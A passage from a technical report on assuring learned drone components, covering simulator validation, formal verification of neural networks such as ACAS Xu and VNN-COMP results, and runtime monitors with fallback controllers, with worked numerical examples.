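The figure for splitting is optimistic because copies share a history and so aren't independent. A good measure of closeness to failure is also hard to find, as *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) acknowledges. For a drone in gusty wind, the distance to the nearest wall is a reasonable choice. For the illustrative detector, engineers might count the images missed so far, since seven misses out of 12 lose the obstacle. But if the detector misses a certain kind of wire in every image, copying the run halfway through doesn't help, because every copy contains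 the same wire and ends the same way.

### Checking the simulator against flight

All these methods estimate how often the drone fails in the simulator. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) reports that control methods learned in simulation often fail to transfer to real drones, and it attributes the gap between simulation and real flight to differences in sensor readings, vehicle motion and the complexity of the surroundings.

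Simulated camera images are particularly important when testing a detector. *AvoidBench* (2023) argues that visual realism has a large effect on how vision-based avoidance performs. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) describes an early check, in which researchers ran a detector trained on real photographs in a rendered scene. But a simulator used to estimate misses must also reproduce those misses, which is harder than rendering objects the detector can recognise. Engineers can test this by photographing wires at surveyed positions, rendering the same views and comparing the detector's results on each pair. If the detector misses 10% of the photographs and 10% of the renderings, but both versions of only 1% of the views, the overlap is no better than chance. The simulator then can't predict which wires the detector will miss, even though the average miss rates match.

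Engineers can validate a simulator's aerodynamics by replaying the commands from a real flight and comparing the simulated path with the real one. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes measuring the gap by correlating simulated and real flight records. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a simulated path that always stays a metre too far from the wall correlates perfectly with the real one. Motor response is a common source of error. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), simulators often assume that motors respond instantly, but the motors of very small drones lag by about 0.15 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a lag that long would add about 2.25 metres to the illustrative drone's 22.5-metre braking distance.

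Engineers can simulate sensor faults by feeding the autopilot frozen images or false accelerations, or by cutting off its satellite signal. The PX4 autopilot supports these tests either in software on an ordinary computer or on real flight hardware connected to simulated sensors, as *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) explains. To check that a simulated fault is realistic, engineers can produce the real fault on the ground, for example by wetting the lens or disconnecting the antenna, and compare the sensor's output with the simulated output. This validates the simulated effect of the fault, but engineers have to use service records to find out how often the fault happens.

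Researchers have also flown simulation-trained drones in real surroundings to see how well the results carry over. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), a drone trained among simple geometric trees completed 20 of 25 flights through a real forest, but it flew less efficiently than in simulation. Even on the successful flights, it avoided most but not all of the trees.

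Engineers can also try to reproduce a simulated failure in real flight. If the real drone doesn't fail, the simulated failure was a false alarm, and only time was wasted. A real failure that the simulator can't produce is more dangerous, and only real flights can reveal it. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) recommends a few well-chosen real flights to confirm simulation results. This is a practical way to find large discrepancies, but a few flights can't rule out rare ones.

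### Correcting the estimate with real trials

A statistical method can use paired trials to correct a simulator's bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots. The researchers run $n$ trials both in reality, with results $Y_i$, and in simulation, with results $f_i$. They then run $N$ more in simulation alone, with results $f_j'$, and calculate

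$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j' + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulator's estimate and the second is the correction. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) calculates a confidence interval for each term and adds the two. The resulting interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but it is wider.

This works well for a robot that succeeds in 60% of its attempts, but it doesn't help much with rare failures. Suppose the illustrative detector's miss probability in simulation is 5e-5. The correction must then also be below 5e-5 to keep the total within 1e-4. By the 3/r rule, showing this takes 60,000 paired encounters without a miss that the simulator failed to predict. Testing the detector directly takes only 30,000 encounters without a miss, so the company would do better to ignore the simulator and count real misses.

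### Conditions nobody modelled

Suppose the simulator includes low sun and rain but doesn't render sunlight glinting off wet metal. In reality, the glare makes a wet wire look like a series of bright fragments, and the detector misses half of such wires. If these wires make up two in 10,000 encounters, they add 1e-4 to the miss probability. In this illustrative example, the simulated estimate is 5e-5, well within the limit, but the true value is about 1.5e-4.

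More runs would reduce the sampling error, but the estimate would still leave out the wet wires. Two million runs would give the 5e-5 figure with a relative error of 10%, and 200 million would reduce that to 1%. If the simulator can't produce an encounter, importance sampling can't make it more common and adaptive stress testing can't find it. A list of conditions wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it would include both rain and low sun.

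Omissions can also make a simulator too pessimistic. Lee and colleagues left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were probably rarer in reality than in their model. But they assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, which makes avoidance easier. Nobody can tell from the simulation alone which omissions matter more.

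The best sources for conditions missing from the simulator are accident reports, customer complaints and flights in unfamiliar places. Engineers can also compare each real encounter with an obstacle to the conditions the simulator covers, even when the detector reported the obstacle correctly. This depends less on luck than waiting for the detector to miss an obstacle, but someone has to notice the relevant differences, such as that a wet wire in sunlight looks different from a dry one.

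### Should simulated hours count as test hours?

The strongest argument for counting simulated failures comes from comparing simulation with the alternatives. Real test flights also miss rare conditions, and staged obstacles are artificial too. A simulator runs the same network, can repeat dangerous encounters safely, and can cover seasons and places that a test programme would never reach. Aviation already relies on such evidence. RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in 2018 after studies based on simulated encounters, including one set of 75 million.

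This approach suits ACAS X better than it suits a camera-based detector. ACAS X takes a few numbers as input, such as the distance and relative altitude of another aircraft, and these are much easier to simulate than the appearance of a wire against wet leaves. Lee and colleagues also used an encounter model built from a large body of US radar data, and no comparable record of drone encounters with wires seems to exist.

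The main argument against counting simulated hours is that they all come from the same simulator. A flaw in its graphics affects every run, so the runs aren't independent tests of whether the detector works in reality. If an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator hides a serious class of misses, a billion simulated runs without a miss can't raise confidence in the detector above about 90%. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) separates simulated from real evidence by drawing its statistics only from simulated flights and treating the few real ones as demonstrations that the system can fly.

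The objection is decisive for the illustrative detector, so an assessor should count none of its simulated hours as flight hours. A simulated failure that engineers reproduce in reality is still strong evidence against the detector. Engineers can also use a simulated miss rate in a safety argument if they state its conditions, such as "5e-5, provided the profile is right and rendered wires are as hard to detect as real ones". They must then support each condition with separate evidence.

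Simulation can still shorten the flight test indirectly, by raising the assessor's prior confidence in the design goal. Under the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, an increase from 50% to 80% reduces the number of clean encounters needed from 33,000 to 17,000. A thorough simulation study might justify part of that increase if the simulator had correctly predicted misses in earlier flights. This is easier to argue for a learned controller, because its inputs are positions, speeds and angles, and every minute of real flight provides data for checking the simulator.

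## Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once, whereas a simulator tries one encounter at a time and leaves gaps between the inputs it tried, even after a million runs. The engineer writes a property, which gives a range for each input and a condition that the output must meet, such as "if another aircraft is directly ahead and within 500 metres, advise a turn". A verification tool then tries to prove that the network meets the condition at every point in the region. If the network fails somewhere, the tool can return a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition. The tool may also run out of time before it reaches a result.

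### Bounds and cases

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the tools work. Let $x$ be a drone's sideways offset from its path in metres, and let the network output a correction speed $y$ in metres per second. Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,x), \qquad h_2=\max(0,-x), \qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

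The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1.2 while $x$ is between −1 and 1.

The quickest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because the calculation lets both neurons reach 1 together, which would require the drone to be a metre to the right of its path and a metre to the left at the same time.

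Case splitting avoids this mistake. A ReLU is active when it passes on its input and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the tool fixes each ReLU as active or inactive, the network becomes a linear formula.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible offsets | Formula | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | $y=x$ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | $y=-x$ | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | $y=0$ | 0 |
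| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | $y=0$ | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, which is below the limit of 1.2, so the property holds. With a limit of 0.4, the tool would have returned a counterexample such as $x=0.5$.

Two neurons give four cases, and $n$ neurons give up to $2^n$, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

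Better bounds reduce the number of cases. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative value $l$ and a positive value $u$, its output never rises above a straight line:

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, this gives $h_1\le(x+1)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-x)/2$. When the tool adds them, $x$ cancels and leaves $y\le1$, which proves the property without any splitting. The linear bounds work better because they preserve how each neuron depends on $x$. The leading tools calculate bounds like these first. If the result is inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and calculate again. If a network has only a few inputs, they can also divide the input region itself. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of each one would create far too many pieces.

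### Collision avoidance as a test case

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design chooses among these five options by looking up their scores in a table, based on distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for existing avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the compressed version performed as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes instead storing the table as a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, which keeps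 every entry exact and leaves no approximation to verify.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that a network's input space is continuous, so these tests can't rule out errors on untested inputs. They checked ten properties on prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their tool extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs them one at a time, splitting a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

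Each property applied to between one and 45 networks, for a total of 171 checks. The tool proved the property in 130 checks, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. It proved, for example, that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead.

Thirty-five of the 36 refutations concerned one property, which stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later learned that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the property was wrong. An engineer therefore has to examine each counterexample before deciding whether to fix the network or the property.

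### What current tools can solve

Researchers compare their tools each year in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove their first property for 41 networks, or 2.7 hours per network, and could not prove it for the other four. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, took one to three seconds for each of the first 45 questions, which appear to test the same property. Graphics processors account for part of the improvement.

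The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main part of the competition. The table shows its results for some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
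| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Levy and Perl write that exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result shows that network size isn't the only factor, since some of its 18 questions allow only one pixel to change. The 94% is also a poor forecast for a drone's detector, because almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

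### Storing a network's mistakes in a table

Because the ACAS X tables already contain the required answers, engineers can check a network against every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They trained networks on all the entries, tested them on the same entries and put the entries the networks got wrong in a small correction table. In flight, the system would round the current state to the nearest grid point and use the network only if the correction table had no entry for that point. The researchers call this combination a safety net.

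| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The network can be trained and tested on the same data because that data contains every entry, though this would normally be a serious mistake. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective LM-04, because development error and error in use are equal on the grid.

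The study demonstrates a way to guarantee correct outputs, but it doesn't show that the networks save memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with at least 4 gigabytes for a full table, but that table covers many more states. Their horizontal system, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft. Storing the correct advisory for every point of the simplified grids, at one byte each, would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in both cases less than the safety net. The researchers estimate that a denser format would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB, and warn that none of their sizes carry over to the real ACAS X.

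The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings around a full circle. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 800 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. An earlier safety net, which Christensen and colleagues review, covered the space between grid points by dividing it into 304,000 boxes. Its developers checked each box with bound propagation and tried case splitting on the undecided ones. Any box they still couldn't verify went into the correction table, but they did this for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time until loss of vertical separation.

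A safety net guarantees agreement with the original table, so it is only as safe as the table's advice. Engineers can't build one for the illustrative obstacle detector because no table gives the right answer for every image.

### Proofs about a whole flight

A network can output reasonable advice at every moment, yet the resulting series of turns can still lead to a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) addresses this problem for ACAS Xu by analysing the networks together with the motion of both aircraft.

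Closed-loop verification begins with a set of possible starting states. A verification tool bounds the network's commands for all of them, uses the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft could be one step later, and repeats the calculation from there. If none of the resulting sets touches an unsafe region, the aircraft is safe for the period analysed.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because each step starts from the result of the last one. For example, a controller might halve a drone's sideways offset at every step by moving the drone back half that distance. If the offset is at most 1 metre, the correction is at most 0.5 metres. A tool that keeps only these two bounds must allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its bound on the next offset is 1.5 metres. After ten steps, its bound is about 58 metres, while the true offset is less than a millimetre. If the tool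 instead records that the correction is minus half the offset, give or take 5 centimetres, its bound after ten steps is about 10 centimetres.

Engineers can show that a drone will remain stable indefinitely by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity $V$ that is zero at the desired state, such as a steady hover, and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers $V$ wherever $V$ is between $c_1$ and $c_2$, a drone that starts in that region will keep approaching the hover until $V$ reaches $c_1$. A verification tool has to check only one step, but from every state in the region.

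VNN-COMP includes this problem for a learned controller of a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Two tools solved all 80 questions, and no other tool solved more than nine. The networks have only 275 parameters and six inputs, compared with about 3,200 parameters and 15 inputs for the experimental PX4 controller.

The proof also relies on a simplified model of the drone, in this case a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. To apply the result to a real drone, engineers need a margin for the difference between the drone and the model. In Hegre and colleagues' PX4 flights, for example, the motors responded differently from the ones in their simulator. If each step lowers $V$ by at least 0.05 in the model, and modelling errors and gusts can raise it by at most 0.02, then $V$ still falls by at least 0.03. Test flights can provide evidence for the 0.02 limit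 but can't prove it.

### No formula for a wire

The main objection to relying on formal verification for perception is that a tool can't prove a detector reports every wire without a formal definition of which images contain one. In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, "an intruder directly ahead" is defined as a range of distances and angles. No such formula describes the images that contain a wire, and if one existed, it could be used as the detector.

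To verify a network that takes camera images, researchers usually describe the scene instead of the pixels. They train a generative network to turn a few numbers about a scene into an image, then connect it to the network they want to verify. They tried this on TaxiNet, which uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. In VNN-COMP, nine tools solved all 60 problems about this network. In 59 cases they proved that the steering command stays within a set margin of a linear formula, which closed-loop verification needs, and in the other they found a counterexample.

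For the illustrative detector, the generator's inputs might be the wire's thickness and distance, the light and the background. A proof would then cover every combination within the chosen ranges, including those nobody thought to simulate. But it would apply only to images the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained only dry wires, the proof would not cover sunlight glinting off wet ones, which the simulator in the previous section also left out. Two numbers are also unlikely to capture every way a runway's appearance can vary.

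A generator can also produce bad images. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one network draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved eight of the benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12. A counterexample doesn't show whether the first network drew the vehicle wrongly or the second misjudged the distance, so someone has to look at the image.

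Engineers can test a generator on the same photographs of surveyed wires that they use to check a simulator. If no generator settings can reproduce a photograph, the proof does not cover the conditions in it. Even with this check, a proof over generated scenes is best treated as very thorough simulation.

### Small changes to an image

Most image benchmarks start from a labelled picture, so they do not have to define what a wire is. The property to be proved is that the network still gives the right answer when every pixel changes slightly, for example by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{2147}$ such variants, which all look the same to a person but are far too many to test.

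The benchmark closest to a drone's detector uses a reduced version of YOLOv2 with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network must keep identifying an object with at least one bounding box, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, moves the camera instead of changing the pixels independently. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The illustrative drone, flying at 15 metres per second and taking ten images per second, moves 1.5 metres between images, which is 150,000 times as far.

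Proofs like these show that the detector would still report a particular wire if the image were slightly noisier. They provide no evidence about a different wire, so they don't provide a miss rate. They are useful for narrower requirements, such as showing that a known amount of sensor noise can't change a correct answer.

Training a network to withstand larger disturbances can make it less accurate. One design in the competition, when trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps, classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under such changes. When the same design was trained for eight steps, its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 57.2%. A drone developer who pursues provable robustness could get a detector that misses more obstacles.

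### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Many verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but flight computers round. A detection score proved to be just above the threshold can therefore still fall below it in flight. Engineers can avoid this by proving that the score exceeds the threshold by more than the largest possible difference between the trained network's score and the flight version's.

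Verification tools also round numbers, because exact arithmetic is slow. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Earlier VNN-COMP rules allowed counterexamples to exceed the limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and the organisers could have counted both answers as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the original input limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed reference version of the network. Ladner and colleagues accept that very close cases may still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

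Tools can also contain ordinary programming errors. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They recorded none in the main part of the competition for Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant. But a clean record is weak evidence that a tool is correct, because the organisers often don't know the right answer. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties of the image transformers hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark excludes cases with easily found counterexamples, so false claims of proof would be hard to detect.

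In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that others can check. Until that is common, running two unrelated tools on the same property is a sensible precaution.

### What a proof adds to a failure target

A proof can contribute to a numerical target even if it covers only part of the operational design domain. Let $c$ be the share of encounters in the operating profile that the proof covers, and $q_u$ the miss probability in the rest. If the detector never misses an obstacle in the covered part, its overall miss probability is

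$$q=(1-c)\,q_u.$$

If a proof covered 90% of the illustrative drone's encounters, $q_u$ could be as high as 1e-3 without exceeding the limit of 1e-4. By the 3/r rule, testers would need 3,000 failure-free encounters outside the proof's coverage instead of 30,000 from the whole profile. This cuts the work by 90% if they stage the encounters, but it doesn't shorten testing in ordinary flight, where only one encounter in ten is uncovered and collecting 3,000 of those still takes 300,000 hours.

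The 90% must be a share of encounters, not of the input region's volume. Levy and Perl describe an exact counting method that divides a region until it can classify every piece, then calculates how much of the region violates the property. It took hours on ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Even an exact share of the volume equals the failure probability only if every point in the region is equally likely to occur in use. If a network fails in a millionth of the region but 1% of real encounters fall there, its failure probability is 1%.

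The proof must also cover whole encounters. For the illustrative detector, it must show at least six detections in 12 images as the drone approaches a wire. No current method seems able to prove this for a realistic camera network and real wires, so an assessor should set $c$ to zero for this detector and rely on testing.

Proofs can be more useful for a learned controller, because its inputs are physical quantities with clear limits. Suppose engineers prove that the illustrative drone stays within its flight envelope in gusts of up to 12 metres per second. If stronger gusts occur once in 1,000 flight hours and one in 100 of them pushes the drone out of its envelope, the drone meets its limit of one departure in 100,000 hours. Engineers can estimate the frequency of strong gusts from weather records, and about 300 staged gusts without a departure would support the one-in-100 figure. Without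 the proof, they would need 300,000 hours of test flight. This saving depends on the motion model being accurate, and departures from other causes, such as faulty sensors, would count towards the same limit.

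## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers who can't prove that a network is safe, or test it for long enough, can use runtime assurance to limit the damage it does. A trusted monitor checks the flight as it happens and, when the drone nears danger, transfers control from an untrusted function to a trusted fallback. Unlike the safety nets described earlier, which correct known errors, a runtime monitor also has to deal with errors nobody has seen. Runtime assurance works much better for a learned controller, whose mistakes show up in the drone's measured speed and tilt, than for a detector, which reports clear air when it misses a wire.

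### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the use of runtime monitors and fallback controllers to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. This design uses a simple controller, which engineers can verify, to protect the system from a better-performing one that they can't verify. The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269, with its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The table applies the standard's main parts to a drone with a learned controller.

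| Part | ASTM's name | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | Complex function | The network outputs motor commands |
| Trusted monitor | Safety monitor | Compares position, speed and tilt with set limits |
| Switch | RTA switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source |
| Trusted fallback | Recovery function | A conventional controller brakes and hovers |

An input manager checks sensor data before the monitor and the fallback use it. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and checks whether related measurements agree. Hegre and colleagues used a similar switch and fallback in their PX4 flights, but they decided themselves when to switch.

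Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If the function's failure calls for level A, the monitor, switch and fallback must all reach level A. The architecture is attractive for learned components mainly because engineers know how to develop a simple monitor to that level. However, ASTM warns designers not to use the architecture as a substitute for designing the untrusted function well.

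A runtime monitor and its fallback controller protect the aircraft only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The designer identifies these conditions and may use the system only within them. For example, if the only fallback is a landing that needs daylight, the designer may not use the system at night, even if the monitor works then.

### Calculating when to switch

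ASTM distinguishes between the threshold at which the monitor triggers and the bounds that the aircraft must never cross. Crossing the bounds means that the runtime assurance has failed, so the monitor must trigger early enough for the fallback controller to keep the aircraft within them.

Suppose the illustrative drone is approaching a wall whose position it knows, and must stay 2 metres away. Let $v$ be its measured speed, $e_v$ and $e_d$ the largest errors in measured speed and distance, $t$ the total delay before braking takes effect, $b$ the braking deceleration and $m$ the required clearance. The untrusted controller may accelerate towards the wall during the delay, at up to $a$. With $u = v + e_v$, the monitor must trigger at a measured distance of at least

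$$d = ut + \frac{at^2}{2} + \frac{(u+at)^2}{2b} + e_d + m.$$

For a drone at 10 metres per second, with $e_v$ of 0.5 metres per second, $e_d$ of 1 metre, a delay of 0.3 seconds, and $a$ and $b$ both 5 metres per second squared, the terms are:

| Reason for the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Braking from 10 m/s | 10.0 |
| Extra braking because the real speed may reach 12 m/s | 4.4 |
| Travel during the delay | 3.4 |
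| Error in measured distance | 1.0 |
| Required clearance | 2.0 |
| Total | 20.8 |

The monitor has to act at about twice the braking distance alone. If a tailwind cuts the braking deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the total stopping distance rises to 24.4 metres. If the designer uses typical values instead of worst-case ones, the drone will fly with fewer restrictions but sometimes stop too late.

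A simple formula is enough for one wall and one direction of travel, but more complicated movements need a prediction. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the basic rule, which is to predict the state one step ahead under the untrusted command, pass the command on if that state is safe, and otherwise use the fallback's command. "Safe" has to mean that the fallback can still recover from that state. A drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already unsafe because no controller can prevent the collision.

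Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states before the flight and store a simplified version. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes one common choice, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a region where a Lyapunov function guarantees recovery. Checking whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid takes little computing time, but the ellipsoid may leave out many recoverable states, which would make the monitor intervene more often than necessary. A drone can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre in flight, which takes more computing time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes designs that store the last trajectory they found to be safe and return to it when needed. These designs don't have to assume the fallback controller is safe.

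### Repeated switching

The boundary moves as the drone slows down, so control can alternate between the network and the fallback. In the example, suppose the monitor triggers at 20.8 metres and the drone starts to brake 0.3 seconds later. By the time it has slowed to 5 metres per second, it is 10.3 metres from the wall, just outside the 9.8-metre boundary for that speed. The monitor can now return control to the network, which may accelerate towards the wall again.

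A simple way to prevent frequent switching between controllers is to hand control back only after the drone has been well inside the boundary, for example by 5 metres, for several seconds. ASTM recommends preventing such switching and requires designers to ensure that changing controllers doesn't cause a harmful jolt.

Another remedy is to blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that calculates

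$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{requested} + \lambda\times\text{fallback}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h},$$

where $h$ is the remaining safety margin and $\beta$ sets how late the fallback takes over. Far from the boundary, $\lambda$ is close to 0. At the boundary it is 1, and the fallback has full control.

In flight tests on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, the aircraft still bounced gently up and down, even with blending, when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the fallback more control near the limit, but they wanted to preserve the pilot's authority. A drone with a learned controller has no pilot on board, so its designer can more easily accept a stronger fallback.

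### What the flight record covers

The best-known system of this kind in service is Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses GPS and a stored terrain map to predict a collision. It waits until the last moment when it can still avoid the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

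Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, but their counts are higher than the 10 pilots and nine aircraft in Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020). The benefit is large because flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

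The count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. Even if the system was needed only on those 12 occasions, the record would show with 95% confidence only that it works at least 78% of the time. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. It would take 149 saves without a failure to demonstrate that figure from service alone at the same confidence level, so the claim must rest mainly on other evidence.

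Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A since December 2022, when they completed 12 test flights, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The Air Current reports that the aircraft monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot.

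In 2023, learned controllers flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging for the controllers, but it provides little evidence about how well a safety pilot or a monitor would catch a dangerous error, since the pilots saw no need to step in.

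More recent flights have given the networks harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points with a controller trained to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a controller that used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts of a real aircraft. Even if none of the 27 involved a dangerous error, the true error rate could plausibly be one in ten. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* mentions April 2026 tests of safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within set limits, but gives no results.

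In a more direct test of guardrails in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force at 14 test points over five flights. The system kept the aircraft within the altitude and position limits, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The tests did not include a neural network, which would have been the component most relevant to drones. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar system with a neural controller for the X-62A, but only in simulation.

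Drones have had fewer demanding trials. Singletary and colleagues describe a quadrotor that braked to a stop from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall, again under a human pilot's commands. ALAADy, a German feasibility study of cargo drones, uses a monitor to end the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area.

| Flights | Untrusted function | What the monitor used | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
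| Auto GCAS | Pilot | GPS and stored terrain | Automatic pull-up |
| X-62A dogfights | Learned controllers | Over 200 aircraft limits | Stabilisation, then a human pilot |
| Guardrails on the X-62A | Human pilot | Aircraft state and preset boundaries | Level turn |
| Guardrails on a quadrotor | Human pilot | Drone state and a preset boundary | Braking |

These flights are evidence for monitors that compare an aircraft's measured state with known limits. A drone designer can reasonably rely on that evidence when using a monitor to keep a learned controller from flying too fast or tilting too far. None of the flights required the monitor to find a wire in a camera image.

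### Monitoring the network's input and confidence

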